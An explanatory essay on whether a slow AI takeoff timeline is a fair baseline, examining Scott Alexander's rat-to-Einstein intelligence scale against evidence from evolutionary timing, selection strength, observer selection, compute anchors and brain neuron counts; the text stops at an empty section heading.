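# Is a slow AI takeoff timeline a fair baseline, or does it assume slow progress?

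## What is the slow timeline, and why is it said to load the dice?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it. Its length determines how much time people would have to notice what was happening and respond. The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) asks how long it would take to get from a machine with human-level general intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group guide to the chapter on this question, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate takeoff months or years, and his fast takeoff minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but wrote that a slow one "cannot be excluded" (quoted in Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously*, 2015).

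The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead defines "slow" by how fast the economy doubles. Under his definition, which Kokotajlo quotes in a study of historical growth, world output must double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff could be over in a few years, which is one reason Tom Davidson, who models takeoffs, dislikes the term, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

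Arguments about takeoff often start by picturing AI becoming as clever as a rat, then a chimp, then an ordinary person, then a genius. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, put dates on these levels in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). The dates describe a takeoff that is slow in Bostrom's sense, and Alexander gave them mainly to attack them. His objection that this slow timeline "is loading the dice" depends on how far apart the levels of intelligence are.

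### One rate, two scales

In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander imagines a scale, loosely modelled on IQ, on which a rat scores 10, a chimp 30, a "village idiot" 60, an average human 100 and Einstein 200. (The village idiot and Einstein are stock labels in this literature for the low and high ends of ordinary human intelligence.) Computers start level with rats in 2020 and gain two points a year, so the number of years between any two levels should be half the gap in points.

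The first step, from the rat at 10 to the chimp at 30, should take ten years at the stated rate and end in 2030, but Alexander prints 2035. The later intervals are correct. Thirty points from chimp to village idiot take fifteen years (2050), forty more to the average human take twenty (2070), and the hundred points up to Einstein take fifty (2120). By 2190 computers reach 340, which is 140 points above Einstein, the same distance that separates Einstein from the village idiot. The error doesn't affect the argument. All the printed dates would be right if the rat scored 0, and if the rat stays at 10, everything after 2020 arrives five years earlier.

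Alexander then respaces the scale so that a flatworm scores 10, a rat 30, a chimp 60, the village idiot 90, the average human 98 and Einstein 100. Computers are again at rat level in 2020 and again gain two points a year. They take fifteen years to gain the thirty points to chimp level (2035) and another fifteen to reach the village idiot (2050). They then need only four years to gain the eight points to the average human (2054) and one year to gain the two points to Einstein (2055). By 2060 computers are at 110, as far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot.

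| Level | Score, original scale | Slow timeline | Score, respaced scale | Rescaled timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatworm | none | none | 10 | no date given |
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 30 | 2035 (2030 by the stated rate) | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |
| As far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot | 340 | 2190 | 110 | 2060 |

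Both timelines advance at two points a year and differ only in how they space the levels of intelligence. Their printed dates match up to 2050, then diverge within the human range, where the climb from village idiot to Einstein takes seventy years on the slow timeline and five on the rescaled one. This difference puts the scenario in a different one of Bostrom's categories. If takeoff is measured from the average human to the last row of the table, it takes 120 years on the slow timeline and six on the rescaled one. A six-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition, and Alexander calls it moderate too.

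Each timeline implies a sharp change of pace when read on the other's scale. Suppose the respaced scale is the true one and someone predicts the dates of the slow timeline. That person expects AI to gain two points a year between chimp and village idiot, 0.4 points a year from there to the average human, and 0.04 points a year from there to Einstein. Progress would slow to a fiftieth of its earlier pace, and no one has given a reason why it should. Now suppose the original scale is true and someone predicts the dates of the rescaled timeline. That person expects two points a year below the village idiot, ten a year from there to the average human, and a hundred a year from there to Einstein, a fiftyfold acceleration that is just as unexplained. The slow timeline assumes steady progress on its own scale, so whether it assumes slow progress depends on which scale is right.

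### The objection

In the terms of the *Superintelligence FAQ*, the argument against the slow timeline runs roughly as follows.

1. The slow timeline gives computers fifteen years to go from rat to chimp, thirty-five to go from chimp to average human, and fifty to go from average human to Einstein.
2. Evolution took about ten times as long over the step from rat-like animals to chimps as over the step from chimps to humans, and it had to redesign several brain structures along the way, where the later step involved only minor changes.
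3. The step from the average human to Einstein took no evolution at all, since it is random variation in a brain that already existed.
4. Steps that were small for evolution are small in general, and so should be small for people building AI.
5. The steps therefore shrink towards the top of the ladder, whereas on the slow timeline they grow.
6. At a steady rate, then, AI would pass from average human to Einstein in about a year.

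Alexander never quite states the fourth premise. He says that an evolutionary and neuroscientific perspective would give a different scale, then gives the respaced numbers. But the argument needs this premise, because the first three are about the slow timeline and animals, while the conclusion is about computers. Someone could accept all of the biology and still think engineers will find the last stretch hard.

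The respaced numbers don't follow closely from the biology either. Rat to chimp and chimp to village idiot are both thirty points, although by Alexander's own account one step took evolution ten times as long as the other. He evidently adjusted the scale by feel. That isn't a serious fault in an illustration, but it makes the respaced scale as much an invention as the one it replaces, and its one-year figure is part of the illustration, not an estimate.

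Alexander was making a point about planning, in answer to people who thought it too early to worry. One of them was the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. On the slow timeline, that attitude is reasonable. By 2050 everyone has noticed the trend and can see that machines will reach average human intelligence in twenty years. For fifty years after 2070, some people are still smarter than the machines and can work with them as equals, test and retest their programming, and build institutions around them. Planning in 2016 for the problems of 2190 would be a waste, because people in 2070 will have so much more to plan with. On the rescaled timeline, those fifty years become one year, and superintelligence arrives five years after that.

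The starkest contrast, fifty years against one, assumes a society that does nothing until AI reaches the average human. A society alarmed by chimp-level AI in 2035 would have 85 years before Einstein-level machines on the slow timeline and twenty on the rescaled one. Twenty years is much shorter, but governments do get things done in that time. So the amount of warning depends on when people start to pay attention as well as on the width of the human range.

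### Whose timeline is it?

Nobody seems to have published the slow timeline as a forecast. Alexander introduces it in the *Superintelligence FAQ* with the word "imagine", and says in capital letters that IQ doesn't work this way and that the scale is just an example. Real IQ scores compare people with other people, so a rat has no score. The same document cites a survey in which leading AI scientists expected human-level AI as early as 2040 on average, with above-human AI shortly after. If that is a fair report, the experts of the time did not expect AI to take fifty years to get from the level of an average human to Einstein's.

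Alexander returned to the subject a year later in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He gave different dates for the view he was criticising, in which AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimp in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. He contrasted this with the possibility that AI reaches the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. He was objecting to the tendency to treat the gap between mice and chimps as about equal to the gap between ordinary people and Einstein, and to space forecasts accordingly, not to the particular dates.

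The argument that this is a mistake comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, whom Alexander credits. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky describes two diagrams from his lectures. One is a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, which is how he thinks intelligence looks in everyday life, where people deal only with other people. The other puts a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a line that extends far to the right. He places the two humans side by side because the distance between them is tiny "in the space of brain designs". Their brains have the same parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, while a chimp's brain differs far more from both.

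That phrase gives the chart a loose unit, but not one anybody could measure directly. A list of shared parts can't supply the measurement, since a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The chart also has no dates or rate of progress, so getting a timeline from it requires assuming that minds close together in design are also close together in development time, which is premise 4 again. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* lays out, and then rejects, the whole argument that humans are nearly identical in design, so the human band must be narrow, so AI will probably cross it very quickly.

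Yudkowsky also offers the best evidence that anyone holds the opposite picture, though it is anecdotal. His colleague Carl Shulman had noticed that some academics who discussed transhumanism seemed to have an evenly spaced scale in mind, running from mouse to chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman and then Einstein. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at Yudkowsky's chart and told him that it seemed wrong, and that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky put the disagreement down to a cultural gap, because he had grown up on science fiction about brains the size of planets and kept the right-hand end of the line for those. He admits in the essay that arguing from fiction is a fallacy. He doesn't report Hofstadter's reasons, if Hofstadter gave any, and because the line has no unit, it is hard to say what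 evidence could have settled the disagreement.

Other writers then repeated the comparison in slightly different forms. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an essay from 2011, compares the gap between the village idiot and Einstein with the gap between the village idiot and a mouse. Bostrom, as Brundage reports him, follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the village idiot and Einstein are probably closer together than Einstein and a superintelligence. This last version is the easiest to accept, and it is compatible with the slow timeline. One can put a superintelligence at 1,000 on Alexander's original scale, which leaves enormous room above Einstein, and still have AI spend seventy years between the village idiot and Einstein. The crossing would be shorter only if the human range were small compared with the steps below it, because a forecaster would have estimated the pace of progress from those steps.

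### What would a point measure?

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who came first and second, but not whether the gap was a second or an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences in score mean equal differences in the thing being measured. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 30 to 40.

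Alexander's two scales rank the rat, chimp, village idiot, average human and Einstein in the same order, but they can't both be right about the sizes of the gaps between them. On the original scale, the gap from average human to Einstein is five times the gap from rat to chimp (100 points against 20). On the respaced scale, it is a fifteenth of the rat-to-chimp gap (2 points against 30). A change of units can't account for this, because changing units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, multiplies every difference by the same number and leaves the ratios between differences unchanged.

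A rate of progress needs an interval scale. "Two points a year" has no content until somebody ties a point to something measurable, because any series of advances, however uneven, becomes steady progress on a suitably stretched scale. A commenter in Grace's reading group asked how one would score a more powerful computer against a weaker one. It might count as twice as smart because it works out twice as many square roots in the same time, or as smarter by some constant amount because it can predict the weather a certain number of days further ahead. If each doubling of computing power added one more day of forecast, the same history of computers would be exponential growth by the first measure and a straight line by the second.

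Some philosophers think that intelligence can't even be ranked. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that talk of intelligence growing exponentially presupposes an ordering, since without one there is nothing to plot. They take general intelligence to be the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they see no principled way of weighting them all into a single number. For any formula that gives a system one score, another formula about as plausible will give it a very different score. This is less of a problem for comparing rats with people than for comparing either with a machine, which may beat every human at one task and lose to a child at the next. It is also less of a problem for a timeline of progress on a single task such as chess, where wins and losses provide a score.

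Anyone who wants to keep the ladder has to say what its points measure. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander lists several candidates: the amount of evolutionary work behind a difference, the number of neurons, measurable differences in brain structure, and performance on various tasks. He had once believed that all of them showed an immense gap between mice and chimps and a trivial one between an average person and Einstein. By 2017 he was no longer sure, because Grace had collected cases in which computers took decades to get from mediocre to outstanding human performance.

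To make sense of those cases, Alexander tried out a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimps 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. This is nearly the same scale he had accused of loading the dice the year before. At two points a year from 2020, AI would reach the average person in 2065 and Einstein in 2115, again fifty years apart. Alexander found the idea shocking and thought it might be entirely on the wrong track, but said it seemed to explain the data very well.

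People can measure brain hardware, but the measurements alone don't determine the spacing. Alexander's example is the encephalization quotient, which is brain size divided by the size expected for an animal of that body weight. He gives 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (five units against two). He didn't know which comparison to use, and the brain measurements couldn't resolve it, because the choice depends on how brain size turns into ability.

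The remaining candidate is development effort: the research, computing power and money that it takes to move an AI system from one level to the next. This is the closest to what a timeline needs, because effort is what developers spend their years on. It fits the equation that Bostrom uses for takeoff, which Grace gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance,

where optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a point stands for a fixed amount of effort, recalcitrance is constant by definition, and the speed of the climb depends only on how much effort people, and eventually machines, put in. Two points a year for a century would then mean that the effort never grows. Bostrom expected it to grow once AI reached human level, as success drew in investment and the systems began to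 contribute to their own improvement, so by his lights even the rescaled timeline is too slow at the top. The drawback of effort as a unit is that nobody knows the price of a step until somebody has taken it.

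## How much does evolutionary time say about difficulty?

Evolution has already produced each step on Alexander's ladder, and biologists can roughly date them. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, he uses the time each step took as a measure of its difficulty. Getting from the first rat-like creatures to chimps took about fifty million years, and getting from chimps to humans took about five million. The dates need some correction, but the harder problem is whether the time a step took shows how difficult it was.

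### The dates

Rats and chimps descend from a small mammal that was neither. Chimps and humans share a much more recent ancestor, an ape that was also neither. So the intervals to measure run from the rodent-primate ancestor to the chimp-human ancestor, and from there to humans.

Most estimates put the split between rodents and primates at 70 to 90 million years ago, and the split between chimps and humans at six to eight million, with some nearer ten. Alexander himself uses about seven million years for the latter in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). If the splits happened roughly 80 million and seven million years ago, the first interval lasted 73 million years and the second seven million. Both of the original figures are therefore about 30 per cent too low, so the ratio of roughly ten to one still holds.

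It is less certain that the ancestors were as clever as the living animals that stand in for them, because rats have also had 80 million years to evolve since the split. If the rodent-primate ancestor was less clever than a rat, some of the 73 million years went into reaching rat level, and the step from rat to chimp took less than 73 million years. The step from chimp to human was likewise shorter than it appears if the chimp-human ancestor was less clever than a chimp.

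One other date in the *Superintelligence FAQ* is badly wrong. Alexander argues that "the few hundred thousand years since australopithecines", the small-brained upright apes of Africa, were too little time for complicated new algorithms to evolve, so the brain must mostly have grown. But the oldest known *Australopithecus* fossils are a little over four million years old and the youngest about two million, while *Homo sapiens* is a few hundred thousand years old.

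The argument is much weaker once the date is corrected. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the length of the same period, which he puts at five million years. He says organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a scaled-up australopithecine brain were enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time.

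### A strict evolutionary scale

On Alexander's respaced scale, the step from rat to chimp is thirty points. If thirty points represent fifty million years, the five million years from chimp to human represent three points. At two points a year, AI that matched chimps in 2035 would match humans a year and a half later.

The respaced scale puts the chimp at 60 and the average human at 98, a gap of 38 points that takes nineteen years to cross. That spacing doesn't follow from Alexander's evidence. At thirty points per fifty million years, evolution would have needed 63 million years to cover 38 points, so the human and chimp lines would have had to split soon after the dinosaurs died out. The bottom of the scale is off as well. The common ancestor of flatworms and mammals lived more than 500 million years ago, at least 420 million years before the rodent-primate ancestor. By the corrected dates,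 that interval is worth over 170 points, but Alexander gives it twenty.

A strict scale would also give the village idiot, the average human and Einstein the same score, 63, because no evolution separates them. AI would then reach all three levels at once. Alexander came close to this view in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, where he suggested that Einstein-level AI might arrive a day after AI of ordinary human ability. By his own evidence, then, the rescaled timeline is far too slow.

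Correcting the dates changes the result very little. If thirty points represent 73 million years, seven million years represent 2.9 points, which take seventeen months. The extremes of the estimates give a range from about one year (if rodents and primates split 90 million years ago and chimps and humans six million) to about two and a half years (if the splits were 70 million and ten million years ago).

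Alexander gets a similar answer another way in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He maps the 500 million years since the Cambrian period onto the history of AI since the Dartmouth Conference, which he dates to 1955. On that scale, seven million years correspond to about one year of AI research. He calls the comparison very unlikely and forced. It also isn't independent support, because both calculations use the same seven million years.

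Selection works by some animals leaving more offspring than others, so the number of generations is arguably a better measure of how much selection took place than the number of years, and small mammals breed much faster than apes. Suppose a generation lasted two years from 80 to 40 million years ago, five years from then until 20 million years ago, when our ancestors were monkey-like, and twenty years among the apes that followed, until the chimp-human ancestor seven million years ago. Those periods contain 20 million, 4 million and 650,000 generations, or nearly 25 million in total. At 25 years a generation, there have been only 280,000 since then. Counted in generations, the step from chimp to human shrinks to a third of a point, and AI would take it in two months.

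| What the points stand for | Rat to chimp | Chimp to human | Value of chimp to human | Time at two points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's respaced scale | not stated | not stated | 38 points | 19 years |
| Years, Alexander's dates | 50 million | 5 million | 3 points | 18 months |
| Years, corrected dates | 73 million | 7 million | 2.9 points | 17 months |
| Generations, corrected dates | 24.65 million | 280,000 | 0.34 points | 2 months |

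These generation lengths are round assumptions, and the earliest one matters most. If the early mammals bred every year, the answer falls to about five weeks, and if they bred every four years, it rises to three or four months. Population matters too, because a large population produces more mutations for selection to act on. If the small early mammals were ten times as numerous as the later apes, and each animal born counts as one trial, the answer falls from two months to about a week. The same fossil and DNA evidence therefore supports answers from a week to a year and a half, depending on what one counts.

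### When would time measure difficulty?

Bostrom's equation sets the speed of progress equal to effort divided by difficulty. The time a step takes is a measure of its difficulty only if the effort behind it stays constant. Animal breeders have a simple rule that makes the same point about evolution:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential.

Heritability is, roughly, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes parents can pass on. The selection differential is the gap between the trait's average among the animals that become parents and its average in the whole population. If clever animals leave no more offspring than dull ones, the differential for intelligence is zero, and a species can go fifty million years without getting cleverer. We could infer from this that intelligence gave no reproductive advantage, but not how hard it was to improve.

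So the calculations above assume that selection for intelligence was about equally strong throughout, acted on populations of similar size, and always favored the same kind of intelligence. If selection was ten times as strong on the human line after the split as it had been on average before it, the seven million years count as seventy million and account for about 29 points, almost exactly the 30 that Alexander put between the chimp and the village idiot. If selection was about 24 times as strong, the step from chimp to average human takes 35 years, as on the slow timeline. If we count generations instead of years, selection would have to have been about 200 times as strong to match the slow timeline.

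Fossils don't show how strongly selection favored intelligence, so we can't look up the factor by which that strength changed. A tenfold rise doesn't seem far-fetched for animals that increasingly competed with one another. Whether a rise like that happened is close to the question Christiano and Yudkowsky have been debating.

### Was selection aiming at what made humans powerful?

Christiano argues in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that evolutionary time is weak evidence of how difficult an ability is to develop. The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes the argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). A chimp's reproductive success depends very little on making technology, doing science or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have made chimps far better at these things may have been possible but not selected for. Selection doesn't favour traits because they will benefit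 distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge, although the group gains enormously. Once circumstances changed and these abilities began to help individuals reproduce, they could improve very fast.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares this to a company that designs better and better products but has never had a sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. They jump because the company had neglected something easy, not because it became a thousand times better at engineering.

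If this is right, a short interval between chimps and humans is no guide to AI. Developers want useful systems at every stage, so they would make the easy improvements as they went, and the gains that came quickly to humans would be spread over earlier stages. An AI built this way wouldn't pass through a chimp-like stage, with good general faculties and no use for them.

Christiano adds a point about probability, which Yudkowsky quotes in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published discussion of *Takeoff Speeds*. The more plausible Christiano's explanation was beforehand, the less we can learn about intelligence itself from the human case. Suppose that, even if intelligence has no threshold beyond which ability explodes, there was a one in two chance that selection would shift in a way that produced a sudden jump. Seeing the jump can then at most double the odds in favour of a threshold.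 If the chance was one in ten, it can multiply them by at most ten. The argument is therefore weaker for anyone who thinks such a shift was unlikely.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky reads the same history as evidence of steady returns. He argues that the evolution of hominids (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimps) shows no sign that each further improvement took ten times as long as the last. Brains grew about fourfold, and selection kept favoring larger brains despite the extra energy they used. The way evolution works also did not change during the history of mammals in any way comparable to the invention of sex. He concludes that intelligence rose in proportion to the accumulated selection behind it, or somewhat faster. He expects researchers who can improve their own minds to do far better than a blind process under steady selection pressure.

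On the respaced scale, the slow timeline has progress falling to a fiftieth of its earlier pace within the human range. Yudkowsky says there is no known reason for difficulty to rise sharply just past human level, and the hominid record is some evidence against a sharp rise just below it. But he admits that the record is hard to quantify. He also says that selection was probably growing stronger over hominid history, which weakens the case for steady returns. If the pressure rose tenfold while the pace of improvement stayed the same, each unit of pressure produced a tenth as much improvement.

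Yudkowsky concedes in the same paper that the difficulty curves for evolution, for human engineers and for AI engineers are "almost certainly different". This is more damaging to forecasts based on evolutionary dates, because the objection to the slow timeline works only if the curves are at least roughly alike. Yudkowsky drew the chart that made the objection popular, but his own argument for a fast takeoff doesn't depend on it.

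In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky answers Christiano with an argument about generality. Chimps can't build a nuclear plant because that requires competence in many fields no chimp ever met, and natural selection was never going to train an animal in each field separately. Yet the brains that selection shaped for chipping hand-axes and outwitting other people can, with some learned additions, build nuclear plants. New genes spread slowly and not too many at a time, so Yudkowsky infers that some fairly small change to a chimp-like brain must open up a great many fields at once. He objects that Christiano doesn't explain how ability grows with investment, and only points out that circumstances differ before falling back on the assumption that progress is smooth.

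Yudkowsky also concedes that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality directly, since neither chimps nor humans evolved to be generally useful. He grants that the AI systems of the time, such as the language model GPT-3, were general in a shallow way that no animal had been. Such systems have no obvious place on the ladder between the rat and the chimp.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo splits Christiano's argument into two claims and doubts both. He gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimps or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. If the claims are independent, the chance that both hold is 15 per cent.

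Researchers overlook things too, as when the field wrote off neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. They also leave most of the design to an automatic training process that they don't fully understand. If they train a system on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over, the system may gain or miss important abilities by accident, as animals did.

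A commenter on the Alignment Forum disputes the first doubt, arguing that such simple changes must exist because humans could not have evolved without them. The commenter thinks the important question is whether developers would fail to find them. The logic seems right, but it depends on what "simple" means. Seven million years of accumulated mutations may be simple by evolution's standards and still be a great deal for an engineer to rediscover.

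In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Alexander writes that Christiano persuaded him not to rely on the chimp comparison. That removes one of the main arguments against the slow timeline but doesn't provide one for it. As Ngo notes, Christiano's gradual takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream view. Nothing in the dispute over selection suggests that AI would take fifty years to get from the level of an average human to Einstein's.

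### Only the winners can look back

People sometimes argue that intelligence can't be very hard to produce, because even blind evolution produced it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examine this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Their worry is that every observer lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. Observers will therefore find that evolution produced them whether intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion.

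Whether human evolution is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on how one should reason about one's own existence, and philosophers disagree about that. On the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random draw from all the observers who actually exist. Those observers find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, whether such planets are common or rare, so the fact that humans evolved is almost no evidence about difficulty. The self-indication assumption instead treats people as a random draw from all possible observers. This favours worlds with many observers, and so worlds where intelligence evolves easily.

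Some of the evidence holds under either assumption. Complex learning and memory evolved separately in several lineages, including birds and octopuses, and humans would still exist if octopuses had never evolved these abilities. So the abilities are probably not a fluke. But this evidence covers only the earlier steps toward human intelligence. Only one lineage has developed science and technology, and Alexander needs evidence about the step from chimp to human.

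The length of the step does offer a clue. Suppose it depended on a lucky event with a small, constant chance λ of happening in any year, and that the planet stays habitable for another W years. Among planets where the event happens in time, the chance that it happens within the first t years is

(1 − e^(−λt)) / (1 − e^(−λW)),

which is very close to t/W when λW is small. The difficulty λ has dropped out. Whether the event would take ten billion years on average or ten trillion, the lucky planets see it at a more or less random moment in the time available. In such a case, how long people's ancestors waited reveals nothing about how hard the step was.

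The seven million years between the chimp-human ancestor and modern humans are decent evidence that this last step wasn't nearly impossible. Earth probably had around a billion habitable years left when that ancestor lived. If the step was a long shot that happened to occur within that time, the chance of it occurring in the first seven million years would be about 0.7 per cent. An Alignment Forum commenter mentions the possibility that humans needed fifty mutations at once and got them by a freak accident. Observer selection could hide how unlikely such an accident was, but it can't easily explain why it came so soon. An earlier step could still have been a long shot, and a step that isn't nearly impossible may still take engineers decades.

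### Counting computation instead of years

Years are a poor unit for comparing evolution with AI development. AI researcher Quintin Pope illustrates this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), where the "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities. Between them, the animals of one generation carry out many billions of steps of learning, but what they learned is lost when they die, and differences in reproduction only slightly shift the balance of traits in the next generation. A developer who trains a model keeps what the model has learned. So evolution may have needed millions of years because nearly everything animals learned was lost with each generation.

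Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to count the learning as well. Her draft report on AI timelines (2020) uses six biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the world. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains from the earliest animals to modern humans, which comes to about 10^41 operations. Another anchor counts only the computation one human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 operations. By these two anchors, training would take about 10^17 times more computation if AI developers had to redo evolution's search than if they could skip it. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 per cent.

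The 10^41 estimate may be too low to serve as a ceiling, though many people treat it as one on the grounds that deliberate engineering should do no worse than blind search. First, it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which might be enormous if intelligence needs a rich environment to develop. The usual defence is that game-playing AI systems have used roughly as much computation as the games they play, but a video game is much simpler than a forest. Second, if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, repeating the whole computation might not produce intelligent animals.

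Cotra set out to estimate the total computation evolution used, but we can roughly divide that total into stages. Suppose that animal brains performed about the same amount of computation in every year since the Cambrian. Evolution had then used 84 per cent of the total by the time of the rodent-primate ancestor, and nearly 99 per cent by the time of the chimp-human ancestor. A developer whose training computation doubled every six months would need about six weeks to get from the rodent-primate amount to the chimp-human amount, and less than four days to get from there to the human total. Even the long stretch of evolution from rat to chimp would therefore take the developer little time, because most of the computation came before it. But this calculation applies only to someone who builds AI by rerunning evolution from the start, and nobody is trying to do that.

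## What do brain measurements say about the distances?

Brain measurements avoid one weakness of evolutionary dates, because we can weigh a chimp's brain or count its neurons, the cells that carry signals, without guessing how strong selection was millions of years ago. But we still have to turn the measurements into a timeline. When Alexander considered the encephalization quotient in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he couldn't tell whether to compare animals by subtracting or by dividing. For neuron counts, that choice changes the timeline by almost thirty years.

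### Counting neurons

Textbooks long stated that the human brain has 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia, the supporting cells. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that none of the senior neuroscientists she consulted in 2007 could name an original source for these figures. By then, she and Roberto Lent had developed a new way to count brain cells, the isotropic fractionator. *All brains are made of this* describes how researchers break up preserved tissue in a detergent solution that destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. They collect the nuclei in a known volume of liquid, so they can count a small sample and scale up. A stain distinguishes the neurons from the other cells.

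This method gives a count of about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part that handles much of perception and thought. The well-known figure of 86 billion is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of four men, a sample that only narrows the average for men to between 73 and 99 billion. A later count of five elderly women, by the same method, gives a range of 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure and stresses how hard it is to obtain suitable brains after death. The cortical count is even less certain, since the three studies compared in *The uniqueness of the human brain* have averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion.

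The usual figure for a chimp, 28 billion neurons, is a prediction. Herculano-Houzel and a colleague calculated it from the size of a chimp's brain and the number of neurons per gram in other primates. A direct count of one hemisphere of one chimp's cortex gave 3.7 billion neurons, which suggests about 7.4 billion for both hemispheres. The counting method is probably not the main source of error here, because Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, got similar results with three techniques on the visual cortex of a single chimp.

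A rat has about 200 million neurons, some 30 million of them in the cortex. The total roughly fits the rule that Herculano-Houzel gives for rodents, in which brain mass grows as the number of neurons raised to the power 1.55. By that rule a rodent brain of 1,500 grams would have 12 billion neurons, so a rat's two-gram brain should have

12 billion × (2 / 1,500)^(1 / 1.55) ≈ 170 million.

### Which measure tracks ability?

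The encephalization quotient became popular partly because humans rank highest on it. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's, so brain size alone can't explain why people are cleverer. The quotient is based on the assumption that part of the brain runs the body and the rest is free for thinking.

Herculano-Houzel gives two good reasons to distrust the encephalization quotient. First, capuchin monkeys have much higher quotients than gorillas, yet gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Second, the quotient depends on which animals are used to calculate the expected brain size. Humans score between seven and eight when compared with mammals as a whole, and a little over three when compared with monkeys and apes. In her own sample of primates, the human brain is within 10 per cent of its expected size.

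In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues tested which of the rival brain measures best tracked general ability in non-human primates. They used an estimate of each group's ability that combined the results of many published laboratory experiments. Absolute brain size did better than the quotient. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* describes this as the consistent result of primate studies, and reports that the neocortex ratio (the size of the newest part of the cortex relative to the rest of the brain) also does well.

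Absolute brain size works less well outside the primates. A cow's brain and a chimp's both weigh about 400 grams. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons, while a capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion, because rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons. A tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain 35 times heavier but a primate brain only 11 times heavier. Ranking the animals by neuron count puts the capuchin above the capybara. Most observers would agree, but they would be relying on their impressions of how the animals behave, not on a test given to both.

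Counting every neuron in the brain causes a different problem, because it puts an elephant as far above a person as a person is above a chimp. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total. Of these, 97.5 per cent were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Counting only cortical neurons gives a more believable order. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion for humans and 6 to 11 billion for elephants and whales. One exception is the long-finned pilot whale, in which one count found about 37 billion.

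Some biologists doubt the whole approach. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, note that neuron numbers in birds and mammals rise with body mass, so a high count need not mean exceptional ability. They also point to small-brained fish that match primates on some cognitive tasks. Among primates, according to *Whatever you want*, body size accounts for more than 90 per cent of the differences in brain size, which makes it hard to say what any extra brain is for. Cortical neuron count is probably the best measure available, but the evidence for it is modest. Even a measure that ranked every species correctly wouldn't show how far apart they are in ability.

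### Subtracting and dividing

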